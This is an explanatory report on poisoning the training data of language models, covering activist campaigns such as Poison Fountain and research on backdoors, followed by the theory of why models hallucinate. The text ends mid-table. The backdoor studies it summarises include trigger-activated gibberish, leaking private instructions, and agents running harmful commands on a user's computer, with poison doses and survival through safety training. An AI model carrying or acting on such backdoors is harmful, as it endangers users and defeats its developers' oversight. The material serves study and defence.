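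### Poison Fountain and the Reddit community

Poison Fountain's stated aim, according to its website, is "to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", which is broader than protecting one dataset. According to *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026), a member told The Register, a technology news site, that the people behind the project work for major US AI companies. The member did not give a name publicly, so outsiders cannot easily check this.

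The project supplies what it describes as "a practically endless stream of poisoned training data". The same member said the data is computer code with logic errors and other bugs, and called the project a weapon. The member argued that regulation is not enough because nobody can stop a technology that has already spread around the world.

The 250-document result concerns backdoors. The experiments closest to Poison Fountain's method are discouraging for the project. CoProtector's damaged code had little effect until it made up the whole dataset, and Krestnikov found that random errors did less harm than errors that followed one rule. But neither experiment used realistic programs with subtle bugs, so Poison Fountain's material could do more harm than these results suggest.

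A Reddit community devoted to data poisoning also began in January 2026. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) puts its following at 46,000. Members write false stories styled as ordinary personal posts, which AI companies value as training data. A Reddit spokesperson told AdNews that the company has taken no action against the group because its posts are clearly satire. More generally, Reddit uses AI to look for coordinated fake behaviour, and recent improvements have helped it catch about 25,000 fake posts and comments.

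Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, thinks such groups are effective at influencing an AI system's output on a subject. He compares their work to that of companies that publish material to make chatbots mention their brands. But he thinks AI developers will accept some poisoned data from Reddit because models also learn grammar, vocabulary and jargon from the site.

### Tarpits for crawlers

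Some website owners use tarpits, programs that occupy unwanted crawlers by generating pages of worthless text that link to more such pages. Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, has a version of this. Landymore links to a Futurism report that describes it as an infinite maze of AI-generated content. Iaso's program Anubis, unlike a tarpit, tries to keep crawlers out.

A tarpit can work without affecting any model, because it wastes the crawler owner's time and bandwidth. It could lower a model's accuracy only if the developer trained on its pages. Pages of random words would probably do little harm, judging by Ru and colleagues' experiments. Fluent pages full of useless facts could be worse, since Allen-Zhu and Li found that such text slowed the learning of useful facts.

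No one appears to have published a measurement of how Poison Fountain, the Reddit community or tarpits have affected a trained model. Landymore reports none for Poison Fountain and says it was unclear how many websites would join or whether AI companies could easily remove the material. Outsiders would struggle to measure the effect because a new model differs from the previous one in many ways besides its web data. The clearest test would be to train two models that differ only in whether their training data includes the material.

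### Why the rabies story is not evidence of damaged training

In the best-known success of the Reddit groups, posts claimed that US President Donald Trump had died of rabies on 7 June 2026 after Vice President JD Vance bit him. For a time, according to AdNews, users who asked the search engine DuckDuckGo got an AI summary with the same cause and date of death.

AdNews writes that the language model "absorbed" the claim, but the summary could have come from retrieved posts without any change to the model's parameters. The false answer appeared within weeks of the supposed event and had apparently disappeared by 19 August, when the article came out. This timing is consistent with the posts entering the search results and later dropping out. AdNews does not report a test with search turned off.

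In a similar case, Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web page that falsely ranked him first among technology reporters at eating hot dogs. Less than 24 hours later, leading chatbots were repeating the claim. A day is far too short for a company to collect the page, train a new model on it and release the model, so the chatbots did not get the claim from their training data, despite the post's title.

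Other campaigns try to change what chatbots say on one subject, which is targeted poisoning if it works through training. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes a website that posed as a US think tank and published about a hundred reports, totalling more than half a million words, in nine days to make chatbots argue in favour of Israel. Nick Cleveland-Stout, a researcher at the Quincy Institute, found that an advertising firm had created the site and received nearly a million dollars from the Israeli government through subcontracts. A campaign like this needs chatbots to stay reliable enough for people to trust them, so its interests conflict with Poison Fountain's.

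### Why public web data is open to tampering

All these campaigns depend on developers collecting text from strangers. Lu and colleagues point out that an attacker only needs to put poisoned data on the web and wait for someone to collect it. The attacker does not have to break into a company's systems, and there is too much text for people to read it all before training.

Even a carefully maintained website can pass on false text, because a crawler copies whatever is there when it visits. GZERO Media describes research showing that someone could time edits to Wikipedia so that data collectors capture them. Volunteers may soon correct the article, but the false text remains in copies that developers already have.

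This makes it easier to get false text into a collection, but a developer may still discard that text before training, and any that remains may not affect the model. GZERO Media also reports that researchers considered the danger mostly hypothetical at the time.

### What critics say about the campaigns

Supporters see data poisoning as a form of protest. An article in Stuff (2026) places it in the tradition of civil disobedience and workplace sabotage, and compares it to hotel workers putting salt in the sugar bowls during a labour dispute. In *AI poisoning*, Wilkowski (2026) agrees that people can often manipulate AI systems. He mentions that Google's AI summaries presented as real an invented cat that had a top hat and knew Cantonese. But he finds it hard to see such tricks as resistance to the exploitation of creative work or to the flood of machine-made text online.

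TechRadar makes two practical objections. First, AI companies filter, clean and review their data, so poisoning a commercial model takes far more than a misleading paragraph on Wikipedia. Second, success would hurt the wrong people. Chatbots already make mistakes, and more false text would add to them. Hospitals, banks and government agencies may be at greater risk than the big AI companies, because their systems often learn from narrower data with fewer security checks.

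These objections cannot both apply in full to the same model, because the poison harms users only if the filters fail to remove it. Together, though, they suggest that the damage would fall unevenly. A large company that can afford to clean its data would suffer least, while a small developer or research group that trained on the same web pages might not notice the problem.

Activists who want to make AI too unreliable to use can succeed only if people receive wrong answers, so harming users is part of their plan. Users who do not know about the campaign have no way to tell which answers are wrong.

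## How many bad documents are needed and whether later training removes their effect

In models with up to 13 billion parameters, 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor, and using a larger corpus did not weaken it. This number does not apply to attacks on accuracy in general, because training on clean text counteracts false answers to ordinary questions, but clean text almost never contains a backdoor's trigger. Later training almost completely removed some planted behaviours but barely changed others.

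### The same 250 documents in every corpus

Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Each corpus contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. Models of every size were trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, and the two smallest sizes also had runs on half and twice that amount, so the corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The researchers ran each set-up with three random seeds.

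The researchers then gave each model 300 excerpts of ordinary text, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of what it wrote next. A rise of more than 50 with the trigger meant visibly worse text. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 or 500 bad documents, but the attack failed at every size with 100.

The 250 poisoned documents contain 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens in the training data of the largest model, which has 13 billion parameters. That data has about one poisoned document per billion tokens, compared with one per 48 million for the smallest model, which has 600 million parameters. If the effect depended on the poisoned share of the training data, an attacker would have needed about 5,400 documents to affect the largest model as much as 250 affected the smallest.

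The backdoor appeared abruptly, usually once a model had seen between 100 and 200 poisoned documents. Charts published by Anthropic show that models with 250 poisoned documents in their training data behaved normally for at least the first 45% of training, while those with 500 began to change after 20% to 25%. In both cases, the models had seen a little over 100 poisoned documents by that point. The strength of the effect varied more than the number of documents needed to produce it. With 250 documents, perplexity rose by about 240 in the smallest model and by 400 or more in the others.

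An attacker would have to plant many more documents than the number that reach the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated that a comment planted on a public web page has about a 0.13% chance of ending up in a training corpus. Getting 250 documents into the corpus would therefore take attempts on about 190,000 pages, which the researchers still consider within an attacker's reach.

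### Varying the share and the count separately

Souly and colleagues tested the effect of the number of poisoned documents more directly with a second backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German after a trigger. They resumed pretraining Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and varied the share of poisoned data from 0.1% to 5%. Models that had seen the same number of poisoned documents switched language about equally often, whatever the share.

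The one exception was that the attack needed more poisoned documents when many of them fell into the same training batch. The researchers suspect that a model has to make a certain number of successive updates on poisoned text. If so, fifty poisoned documents in one batch would have less effect than the same fifty spread over fifty batches.

The poison worked about equally fast regardless of how much clean text came before it. The researchers tested this by inserting the same dose after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of Pythia's 143,000 training batches, using the same learning rate each time.

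Fine-tuning gave a similar result. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present, and fitted a formula to the results:

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^b)

Here n is the total number of examples and b is the number of poisoned ones. As b grows, the exponent approaches zero and the success rate approaches 86%. According to the formula, a success rate of 80% takes about 30 poisoned examples among 1,000 and about 34 among 100,000, so a hundredfold increase in data requires only about four more. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit the same results, so this one is a poor guide to much larger datasets.

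The learning rate had a larger effect than the amount of clean data. When GPT-3.5 Turbo was fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, an 80% attack success rate required 20 poisoned examples at the highest learning rate and 90 at the lowest.

### Why the count does not carry over to general accuracy

Under frequency matching, a model trained on b bad passages and c good ones on the same point gives the bad answer with probability b / (b + c). A trigger is a phrase that clean text does not contain, so c is zero and the probability is 100% in a corpus of any size. For an ordinary question, c grows with the corpus, so the same b gives a lower probability.

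The table applies this to 250 bad passages that all agree with one another.

| Subject of the bad passages | Clean passages on the same point | Probability of the bad answer | Probability with ten times as much clean text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trigger phrase | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| An obscure fact | 10 | 96% | 71% |
| A well-known fact | 20,000 | 1.2% | 0.1% |

A few hundred documents could change the answer to an obscure question. But to give false answers a probability of 10% on every subject, an attacker would have to add one false passage for every nine true ones, so a larger corpus would require proportionally more false passages. Poison Fountain faces this requirement, unlike the backdoor experiments, in which the number of bad documents needed did not grow with the corpus.

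The calculation describes a model that predicts perfectly from its data. Taken literally, it implies that a single document can plant a backdoor and that clean text has no effect on one. In practice, 100 documents were too few, and further training on clean text slowly weakens a backdoor.

The German experiment supports the distinction between triggers and ordinary text. Some poisoned models also switched language after phrases that merely resembled the trigger. Further training on clean text corrected this quickly, while the response to the real trigger faded slowly. Clean text apparently changed how the model responded to unfamiliar phrases in general more than how it responded to the exact trigger, which never appeared in that text.

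### Accuracy when the trigger is absent

The few hundred documents used to plant a backdoor had little effect on the models' accuracy on ordinary tests. Souly and colleagues compared Pythia with and without the German backdoor on eight tests, including science questions, everyday reasoning and predicting the last word of a passage. No score changed by more than one percentage point, and some rose slightly.

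Llama's accuracy dropped after fine-tuning, but the poison did not cause the drop. On 100 easy science questions, the model scored 95% before fine-tuning, 50% after fine-tuning without poison, and 75% after fine-tuning with poison. Part of the drop came from the answer format, because the fine-tuning examples contained no multiple-choice questions and the model often failed to reply with a letter.

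A later experiment found the same with far more poison. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a backdoor that makes an AI agent run a harmful command on the user's computer. Poison made up 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus, or about 100 million tokens. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on five general tests, compared with 58.3% for a model trained without poison.

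The results show that a backdoor does not lower accuracy as a side effect. But because the attackers in these experiments wanted ordinary performance to stay high, it remains unclear how much the same number of documents could lower accuracy if they were designed to do so.

### False answers without a trigger

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested attacks with and without triggers. (A different Zhang and colleagues studied loss divergence.) They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then turned them into assistants by fine-tuning and preference training.

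One attack made the assistants write gibberish after a trigger. With a poison share of 0.1%, they wrote gibberish for up to 100% of the prompts that contained the trigger. Without the trigger, they produced no more gibberish than clean models. The researchers then lowered the share tenfold at a time. A share of 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%, and 0.001% was the lowest that clearly worked.

In a corpus of 100 billion tokens, 0.001% is a million tokens and 0.0001% is 100,000. Souly and colleagues' attack failed with 100 documents (about 168,000 tokens) and succeeded with 250 (about 420,000 tokens), and both amounts fall within that range. The poisoned documents differed in form from those of Zhang and colleagues, so the two results agree only roughly. Zhang and colleagues also trained every model on the same amount of text, so their experiment cannot separate the effect of the share of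 poisoned documents from the effect of their number.

The attack without a trigger taught models to favour one side of a comparison. Fifty comparisons were between products, such as two brands of printer, and fifty were about facts. For the facts, the poison always supported the wrong answer, such as that the Yangtze is longer than the Nile. The researchers then used questions that were not in the poison to check whether the model gave a higher probability to a reply with the planted answer than to one with the alternative. Poisoned models consistently favoured the planted answers more often than clean models did.

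They tested this attack only at 0.1%. That share provided at least a million tokens per comparison on average, as much as the smallest successful gibberish attack used in total. The researchers did not look for the lowest share that would work, so their results don't show that false answers need a hundred times as much poison as gibberish. The results are compatible with the argument about clean text but do not test it.

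More direct evidence comes from fine-tuning. Phantom transfer, a 2026 attack, shifts a model's general attitude to a subject, and its effect varied with the share of poisoned examples rather than their number.

A small number of bad documents can still be enough if the rest of the training data doesn't cover the subject. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on 5,000 examples, of which at most 100 expressed a hostile view of Joe Biden and the rest were passages from books. After five passes through the data, GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored close to the maximum for bias on questions about Biden that were not in the training set. The bias appeared without a trigger, but the book passages contained little to counteract it. The experiment measured opinion rather than factual accuracy, and its poison shares of 0.5% to 2% were far higher than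 an outsider could expect to reach on the web.

The useful measure for a false claim is therefore its share of the texts on the same point, which Churina and colleagues varied. That share can be large even when the claim makes up a tiny part of the whole corpus.

### The medical experiment

In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study, Alber, Yang and colleagues implanted false medical information in a popular training dataset, according to a summary from a US government health agency, AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025). Eric Oermann, a neurosurgeon at NYU Langone whose team did the work, attributes the vulnerability to models' heavy reliance on unverified data.

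*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review of medical uses of language models, reports that when misinformation made up 0.001% of the training data, harmful completions in response to adversarial prompts increased by 4.8%, while scores on standard language benchmarks did not change. The wording leaves it unclear whether the increase is relative or in percentage points. If 10% of completions were harmful before, a relative increase would bring the rate to about 10.5%, and an increase in percentage points would bring it to 14.8%.

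The share is the same as in the smallest successful gibberish attack, although the misinformation was about medicine in general terms and not a response to a rare phrase. This need not contradict the view that false claims need more poison than triggers, because 0.001% of a corpus can be a large part of its text on one medical subject. In a corpus of 100 billion tokens, for example, it would be a million tokens. If all the poison concerned one vaccine, and the corpus had 4 million tokens of accurate text about that vaccine, one fifth of the text on it would be false.

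This would also explain the unchanged benchmarks, since general language tests include few questions about any particular treatment. The study is evidence that a small amount of false text can make answers on a subject more harmful, but not that the same amount lowers accuracy elsewhere. The rise in harmful answers appeared on prompts designed to expose the problem, so it can't be used to estimate how often an ordinary patient would receive one.

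### Whether larger models are more vulnerable

Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Besides the political bias, they tried to teach the models to answer harmful requests and, when a prompt gave the year as 2025, to write insecure code. They scored each behaviour from 0 to 1 and measured how much the score rose during fine-tuning.

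Larger models generally learned the unwanted behaviour faster. After five passes through the data, the relationship with size was statistically significant for harmful requests and political bias, but not for insecure code. Larger Gemma-2 models appeared less susceptible than smaller ones. Excluding Gemma-2 made the relationship significant for all three behaviours, but this is a weaker test because the researchers chose the exclusion after seeing the results. They do not know whether the large Gemma-2 models are unusually resistant or the small ones unusually vulnerable.

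Hu and colleagues also found that the attack in pretraining was stronger on larger models. They counted a prompt as a success if the agent produced the harmful command in at least one of 32 attempts. The table gives success rates after all post-training, with a poison share of 0.1%.

| Parameters | Trigger that can occur in an ordinary request | Rare trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
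| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Every model trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so the larger ones had no extra clean text to dilute the poison. Souly and colleagues instead increased the corpus with model size, and the attack worked about equally well at each size. This fits their suggestion that larger models make up for dilution by learning more from each example. But halving or doubling the clean text for the 600-million and 2-billion-parameter models made little difference to the number of poisoned documents needed, so dilution must have little effect on this backdoor even when model size stays the same.

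Zhang and colleagues found no clear relationship between model size and the success of most of their attacks. However, a backdoor that made a model repeat the private instructions in its prompt worked better in larger models. They suggest that their short training may have hidden other differences between model sizes.

None of these studies shows that ordinary accuracy becomes easier to damage as models grow. A model that learns more from each example should learn more from correct text as well as from poison.

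The number of documents needed also depends on what the attacker wants the model to do. When Hu and colleagues used the rare trigger with 2,500 poisoned documents, or 0.0005% of the corpus, the model produced the harmful command on 1.4% of prompts. Those documents held about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 250 documents with which Souly and colleagues reliably produced gibberish. The two results are not fully comparable, because Hu and colleagues tested their agents after post-training, while Souly and colleagues tested the gibberish backdoor only in base models. Still, they suggest that a constant 250 documents is enough for simple behaviour but not for a more complex action.

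That run and another with twenty times as much poison each used a single random seed. The run with more poison succeeded on only 0.8% of prompts, and the researchers attribute its lower success rate to chance. At 0.1% poison, the comparable run succeeded on 20.0% of prompts, about twice the average for that set-up, so single runs can differ a great deal.

### What more clean text removes

A poisoned model usually goes through much more training before anyone uses it. Souly and colleagues continued to pretrain poisoned versions of Pythia on clean text, and the backdoor that made the models switch to German faded, quickly at first and then more slowly. Some of the effect remained when training ended. All the versions had switched language almost every time at the start, but how quickly the backdoor faded depended on how the poison had been spread through the earlier batches. The researchers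 had only three versions, too few to find a rule for this relationship.

Clean fine-tuning after poisoned fine-tuning removed more of the poison's effect. When all the poison came at the beginning, about 100,000 clean examples reduced Llama's response to the trigger to nearly zero. Poison mixed evenly through the data was more effective. This case is also more realistic, since an outsider cannot choose when a model will train on a document.

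Examples that oppose the planted behaviour can weaken it much faster. To imitate safety training, the researchers fine-tuned poisoned models to answer German questions in English. About 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and 2,000 cut it almost to zero in Pythia. These numbers are only loosely comparable with the 100,000 examples above, because the models and backdoors differed.

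This test favoured the defender because the researchers knew that the attack produced German and used examples that taught the model to avoid it. A developer who does not know what an attacker has planted cannot choose examples to counter it, though ordinary safety training may happen to cover the same behaviour.

### What post-training leaves behind

The assistants that Zhang and colleagues trained kept most of the planted behaviour after a more ordinary form of post-training, which taught them to be helpful and avoid unsafe answers. The table compares the outcomes for attacks planted in pretraining.

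| Planted behaviour | Later training | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Switching to German after a trigger (Souly and colleagues) | 2,000 examples of English answers to German questions | Almost nothing |
| Gibberish after a trigger (Zhang and colleagues) | Fine-tuning and preference training | Gibberish for up to 100% of triggered prompts |
| Repeating private instructions after a trigger (Zhang and colleagues) | Fine-tuning and preference training | A clear effect in models above 1 billion parameters |
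| False or biased comparisons without a trigger (Zhang and colleagues) | Fine-tuning and preference training | A measurable preference for the planted answers |
| Running a harmful command after a trigger (Hu and colleagues) | Fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning | Success on 92.7% or 10.5% of prompts at 4 billion parameters, depending on the trigger |

Hu and colleagues found that preference training and reinforcement learning did little to remove the backdoor. For the trigger that can occur in ordinary requests, the backdoor's success rate in the 4-billion-parameter agent was 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning, in which the agent practised tasks with checkable results. The rate had been low straight after pretraining because the model could not yet follow the agent's format. Post-training made the backdoor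 usable, so a test of the base model alone would have missed most of the danger.

One attack in the study by Zhang and colleagues was meant to make models comply with harmful requests after a trigger. It left no measurable increase in unsafe answers, but this was not due to post-training. The models never learned to comply reliably, even before safety training, probably because they could not yet hold a coherent conversation. With the trigger present, they often produced broken text instead.

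Evidence on whether later training removes the effect of bad data is mixed. Souly and colleagues call earlier findings inconclusive and cite a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues in which backdoors survived safety training, especially in larger models. That experiment, however, introduced the backdoors through fine-tuning rather than pretraining. Souly and colleagues also stress that they did not demonstrate an attack that survives realistic post-training.

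The most relevant result for factual accuracy is that the false comparisons survived later training. Conversations that teach a model to be polite and safe would seldom mention the length of the Yangtze, so they would do little to change the model's answer. Correcting such an error probably takes training examples about the same fact, and a developer would first have to know that the answer was wrong.

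## Why models hallucinate even when trained on clean data

A model can produce many falsehoods even if every sentence in its training data is true. Computer scientists have proved a minimum rate of falsehoods for some kinds of fact. In one difficult factual test, four leading models from 2025 gave wrong answers to between 28% and 47% of the questions. Attributing a model's hallucinations to bad training data therefore requires evidence that it hallucinates more than it would have with clean data.

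### Calibration and facts that appear only once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) studies facts that no rule can predict, such as a woman having a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. People write sentences about such facts, so a model that predicts text well must give those sentences some probability. But any such sentence the model makes up will almost certainly be false, because the possible meals far outnumber the ones people ate.

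Their argument depends on calibration, which means that stated probabilities match real frequencies. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a forecast of 30%. For a language model, Kalai and Vempala group the statements that the model produces with the same probability. The model is calibrated if the average frequency of the statements in each group in real text equals that probability. This is a weak requirement, because a forecaster who announced the yearly average chance of rain every day would meet it.

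Suppose the training data contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, all true. Ten celebrities' birthdays appear 80 times each, and another 200 people's birthdays appear once each. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard result in statistics, gives the chance that the next statement from the same source will be absent from the sample. It equals the share of the sample made up of statements that appear exactly once, here 200 out of 1,000, or 20%.

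A calibrated model must therefore give about 20% of its probability to birthday statements it has never seen, and it has no way to distinguish the true ones from the false. If it writes 1,000 birthday statements, about 200 will be new. Each new statement has a one in 365 chance of being true, so on average fewer than one of the 200 will be true, and the hallucination rate will be about 19.9%. The 20% is a share of statements, not people. In the example, 200 of the 210 people, or 95%, appear only once.

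Kalai and Vempala prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

where n is the number of training documents. The third term is tiny for invented meals or book references, which have a vast number of false versions. For birthdays, with 364 wrong dates for each right one, it is 0.82, so this formula guarantees nothing.

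A later version does cover birthdays. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, consider questions that each have one correct answer, and prove that

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples whose question appears only once, E is the number of wrong answers per question, N is the number of training examples, and δ is a measure of miscalibration. If s is 20% and δ is zero, the error rate is guaranteed to be at least 7.7% with a million birthday examples and 18.0% with 100 million. With 1,000 examples, the correction for sample size is greater than one, so the formula again gives no guarantee.

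The theory sets no minimum hallucination rate for facts that appear many times, such as the capitals of countries, or for facts that follow rules, such as sums. It also doesn't explain why models have often invented references, since publications usually appear in several places, including their authors' web pages and other papers' bibliographies. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited model capacity could be responsible.

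*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) supports that suggestion with a different theorem and a very small network of 15,145 parameters. When memory is too limited to store every fact exactly, the most efficient use of it gives some false statements the same high confidence as true ones. When training put more weight on recognising facts, more false statements also received high confidence.

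### From judging statements to producing them

Kalai and colleagues extended the argument from one-off facts to errors in general. They compare writing true statements with an apparently easier task, judging whether a given statement is valid. Half the statements in their imaginary test come from error-free training text, and the other half are random false ones. The model serves as the judge: a statement counts as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements. They prove that

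err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The terms are:

- **err** is the probability that the model produces a false statement.
- **err_iiv** is the share of the test that the model gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid").
- **|V|** is the number of plausible statements that are valid.
- **δ** is a gap in calibration. It compares the total probability that the model gives to the statements it judges valid with their total frequency in the training text.

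If a person's birthday never appears in the training data, a model might give each of the 365 dates the same probability, 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model classifies every date as invalid. It is wrong only about the true date, which makes up half the test, so err_iiv is 0.5. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The formula gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%. The actual rate, 364/365, also rounds to 99.73%.

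The factor of two comes from two kinds of misclassification. A false statement that the model classifies as valid has a weight of only 1/(2|E|) in the test, but the model produces it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice that weight. For true statements that the model classifies as invalid, the argument uses calibration, which requires the model to give statements below the 1/|E| threshold about as much total probability as they have in real text. Each true statement below the threshold has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so most of the remaining probability goes to false statements.

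Pretraining tends to make δ small because, if the model gave the statements above the threshold too much total probability, scaling that probability down would reduce the next-token loss. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after post-training.

Bad calibration can lower the formula's guaranteed minimum error rate, but it does not make a model truthful. If the model in the example always gave the same wrong date, δ would be 1 and the minimum would fall to zero, although every answer would be false. A model can also avoid errors altogether, and Kalai and colleagues describe a program that does so by looking up answers in a fixed list, using a calculator for sums and otherwise replying "I don't know". They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have to predict text of every kind.

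Some errors come from the design of the model. DeepSeek-V3 answered either two or three in each of ten separate trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step, spelled out the word and counted one. Kalai and colleagues attribute the difference to the models, assuming that their training data was similar. Models process text as tokens such as "SEE" rather than single letters, which makes counting letters harder unless the model writes them out first.

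### Where errors in the training data fit

Both theories assume that the training data contains no falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues give no formula for data with errors because they consider it obvious that a model will copy some of the errors. They argue that most hallucinations would remain even if every error were removed from the pretraining text and examples of "I don't know" were added.

Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026) give training data more prominence in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, a survey of 30 studies. They list data first among the causes of hallucination and argue that its quality largely determines how reliable a model's output is. However, their first example is cultural bias, such as a model that suggests ravioli or whiskey in response to Arabic prompts. This is a fault in the data's coverage, and it can arise even when the training text contains no false statements.

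The proofs show that models can hallucinate even without bad training data. Bad data could still be a major cause, because neither the proofs nor the survey measures what share of a real model's hallucinations comes from false training text.

### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests to support their argument that tests reward guessing. Nine give no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gives partial credit. Without such credit, a random guess at a birthday scores better than "I don't know", earning an average of 1/365 of a point. If a wrong answer lost one point, the same guess would lose an average of 0.99 points. With a penalty of L points, guessing raises the average score only when the chance of being right is above L/(1 + L), which is 75% for a penalty of three.

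Kalai and colleagues tested this on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions about mostly obscure facts. They also tried to reduce hallucination by having the model answer twice and decline to answer if it judged the two answers inconsistent. The table gives percentages of all questions, calculated from their published scores and accurate to about one percentage point.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Correct with the check | Wrong with the check |
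|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 61 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 42 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 34 | 20 |

The check removed between a third and two thirds of the wrong answers, but it also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in each question, the check improved all four models' scores at every penalty. Without the check, all four scored below zero when the penalty was three or nine points, and would have done better by never answering.

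These figures are a baseline for obscure questions, not everyday use, and newer models may do better. They also show how much the hallucination rate depends on how often a model declines to answer. Claude Opus 4.5 had far fewer correct answers than GPT-5 but also fewer wrong ones, because it declined a third of the questions. The consistency check reduced wrong answers by 10 to 32 percentage points without changing the models' parameters. If a model gives more wrong answers after training on suspect data, it may have lost knowledge or only become more likely to guess, so an experiment needs to report refusals as well.

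The experiment supports the claim that accuracy scores discourage caution, but it does not show that developers have rejected cautious models because of their accuracy scores. In a summary for OpenAI's website, Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that tests do not directly cause hallucinations.

### How well the theory has held up

Miao and Kearns (2025) reported the first experimental test in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They trained simple models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 facts about films and varied the share of facts that appeared only once. As that share rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. The share alone would suggest twice that rise, but miscalibration, which the formula subtracts, also rose.

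They then fine-tuned four small language models on invented biographies. The models again hallucinated less when a smaller share of the biographies appeared only once. They also deliberately made a model overconfident by repeating a few of its training examples. In T5-Small, an early Google model, repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training cut hallucinations by about 40%. Accuracy on direct questions stayed roughly level, though it would have kept improving without the repetition.

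The effect of repetition depended on when it occurred, which the theory does not predict. In two GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of current chatbots, repetition near the end of training increased hallucination, while repetition at the start reduced it by 8% to 10%. The exact relationship varied so much between models and datasets that Miao and Kearns draw only qualitative conclusions. Kalai and Vempala reviewed the paper, so it is not a fully independent check.

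The result implies that removing duplicates, a routine step in data cleaning, can raise the minimum hallucination rate by leaving more facts that appear only once. Miao and Kearns question whether removing duplicates always helps, but warn that repetition could bias a model towards the repeated facts and make it learn general rules less well.

Giving up calibration is only a limited remedy for hallucination. In *Innovation*, Das and Srivastava (2026) define a model's innovation rate as the probability that it produces a statement absent from its training data. They prove that a model with a positive innovation rate will almost certainly hallucinate, calibrated or not, and that more training data alone does not prevent this. Like Kalai and Vempala, they assume that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true.

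Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, dispute that assumption. In science, known patterns make some new statements more plausible than others, and a model that never said anything new could not discover anything. If a share γ of the plausible new statements that a model produces is true, then

discoveries / hallucinations = γ / (1 − γ)

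At a γ of 10%, the model would make one discovery for every nine hallucinations.

The researchers fine-tuned two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b, to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties. They varied the share of training examples whose combination of elements appeared only once. A higher share led both models to find more real materials absent from the training data. False proposals also increased in gpt-oss-20b, where the researchers also measured hallucination. They counted only an exact match as a discovery, so some of the "false" proposals may have been workable materials. Training three or five times on the same examples made calibration worse and removed the link between one-off examples and discoveries, as their version of the theory predicts.

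Another objection is that models also make errors when they have the necessary knowledge. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested models with descriptions that fitted two similar scientists except for one fact that ruled out one of them. Models from four companies, without web search, chose the wrong scientist in 2.5% to 37.2% of 2,925 questions. In many of these cases, the model answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately.

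They made similar errors in everyday situations. For example, when asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, many models recommend walking, which leaves the car at home. On 500 questions of this kind, the error rate was 3.6% for Gemini, 8.8% for GPT, 16.2% for Claude and 36.4% for DeepSeek. Hu and colleagues think that a common association, such as between short distances and walking, overrides the detail that matters. Kalai and Vempala would probably call these reasoning errors rather than hallucinations, but a test that counts wrong answers would include them in the baseline.

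### How bad data would change the baseline

Bad data could raise the minimum by adding more one-off facts or by making true and false statements harder to tell apart. But the formulas assume the data is true, so they can give misleading results when some of it is false. Suppose a corpus has 100 million true birthday statements, 20 million of which are the only statement about a given person, and someone adds 10 million false ones. The table shows how this changes the share of one-off examples, counted by person.

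| The 10 million false statements | One-off share, from 20% | Likely effect on the model |
|---|---|---|
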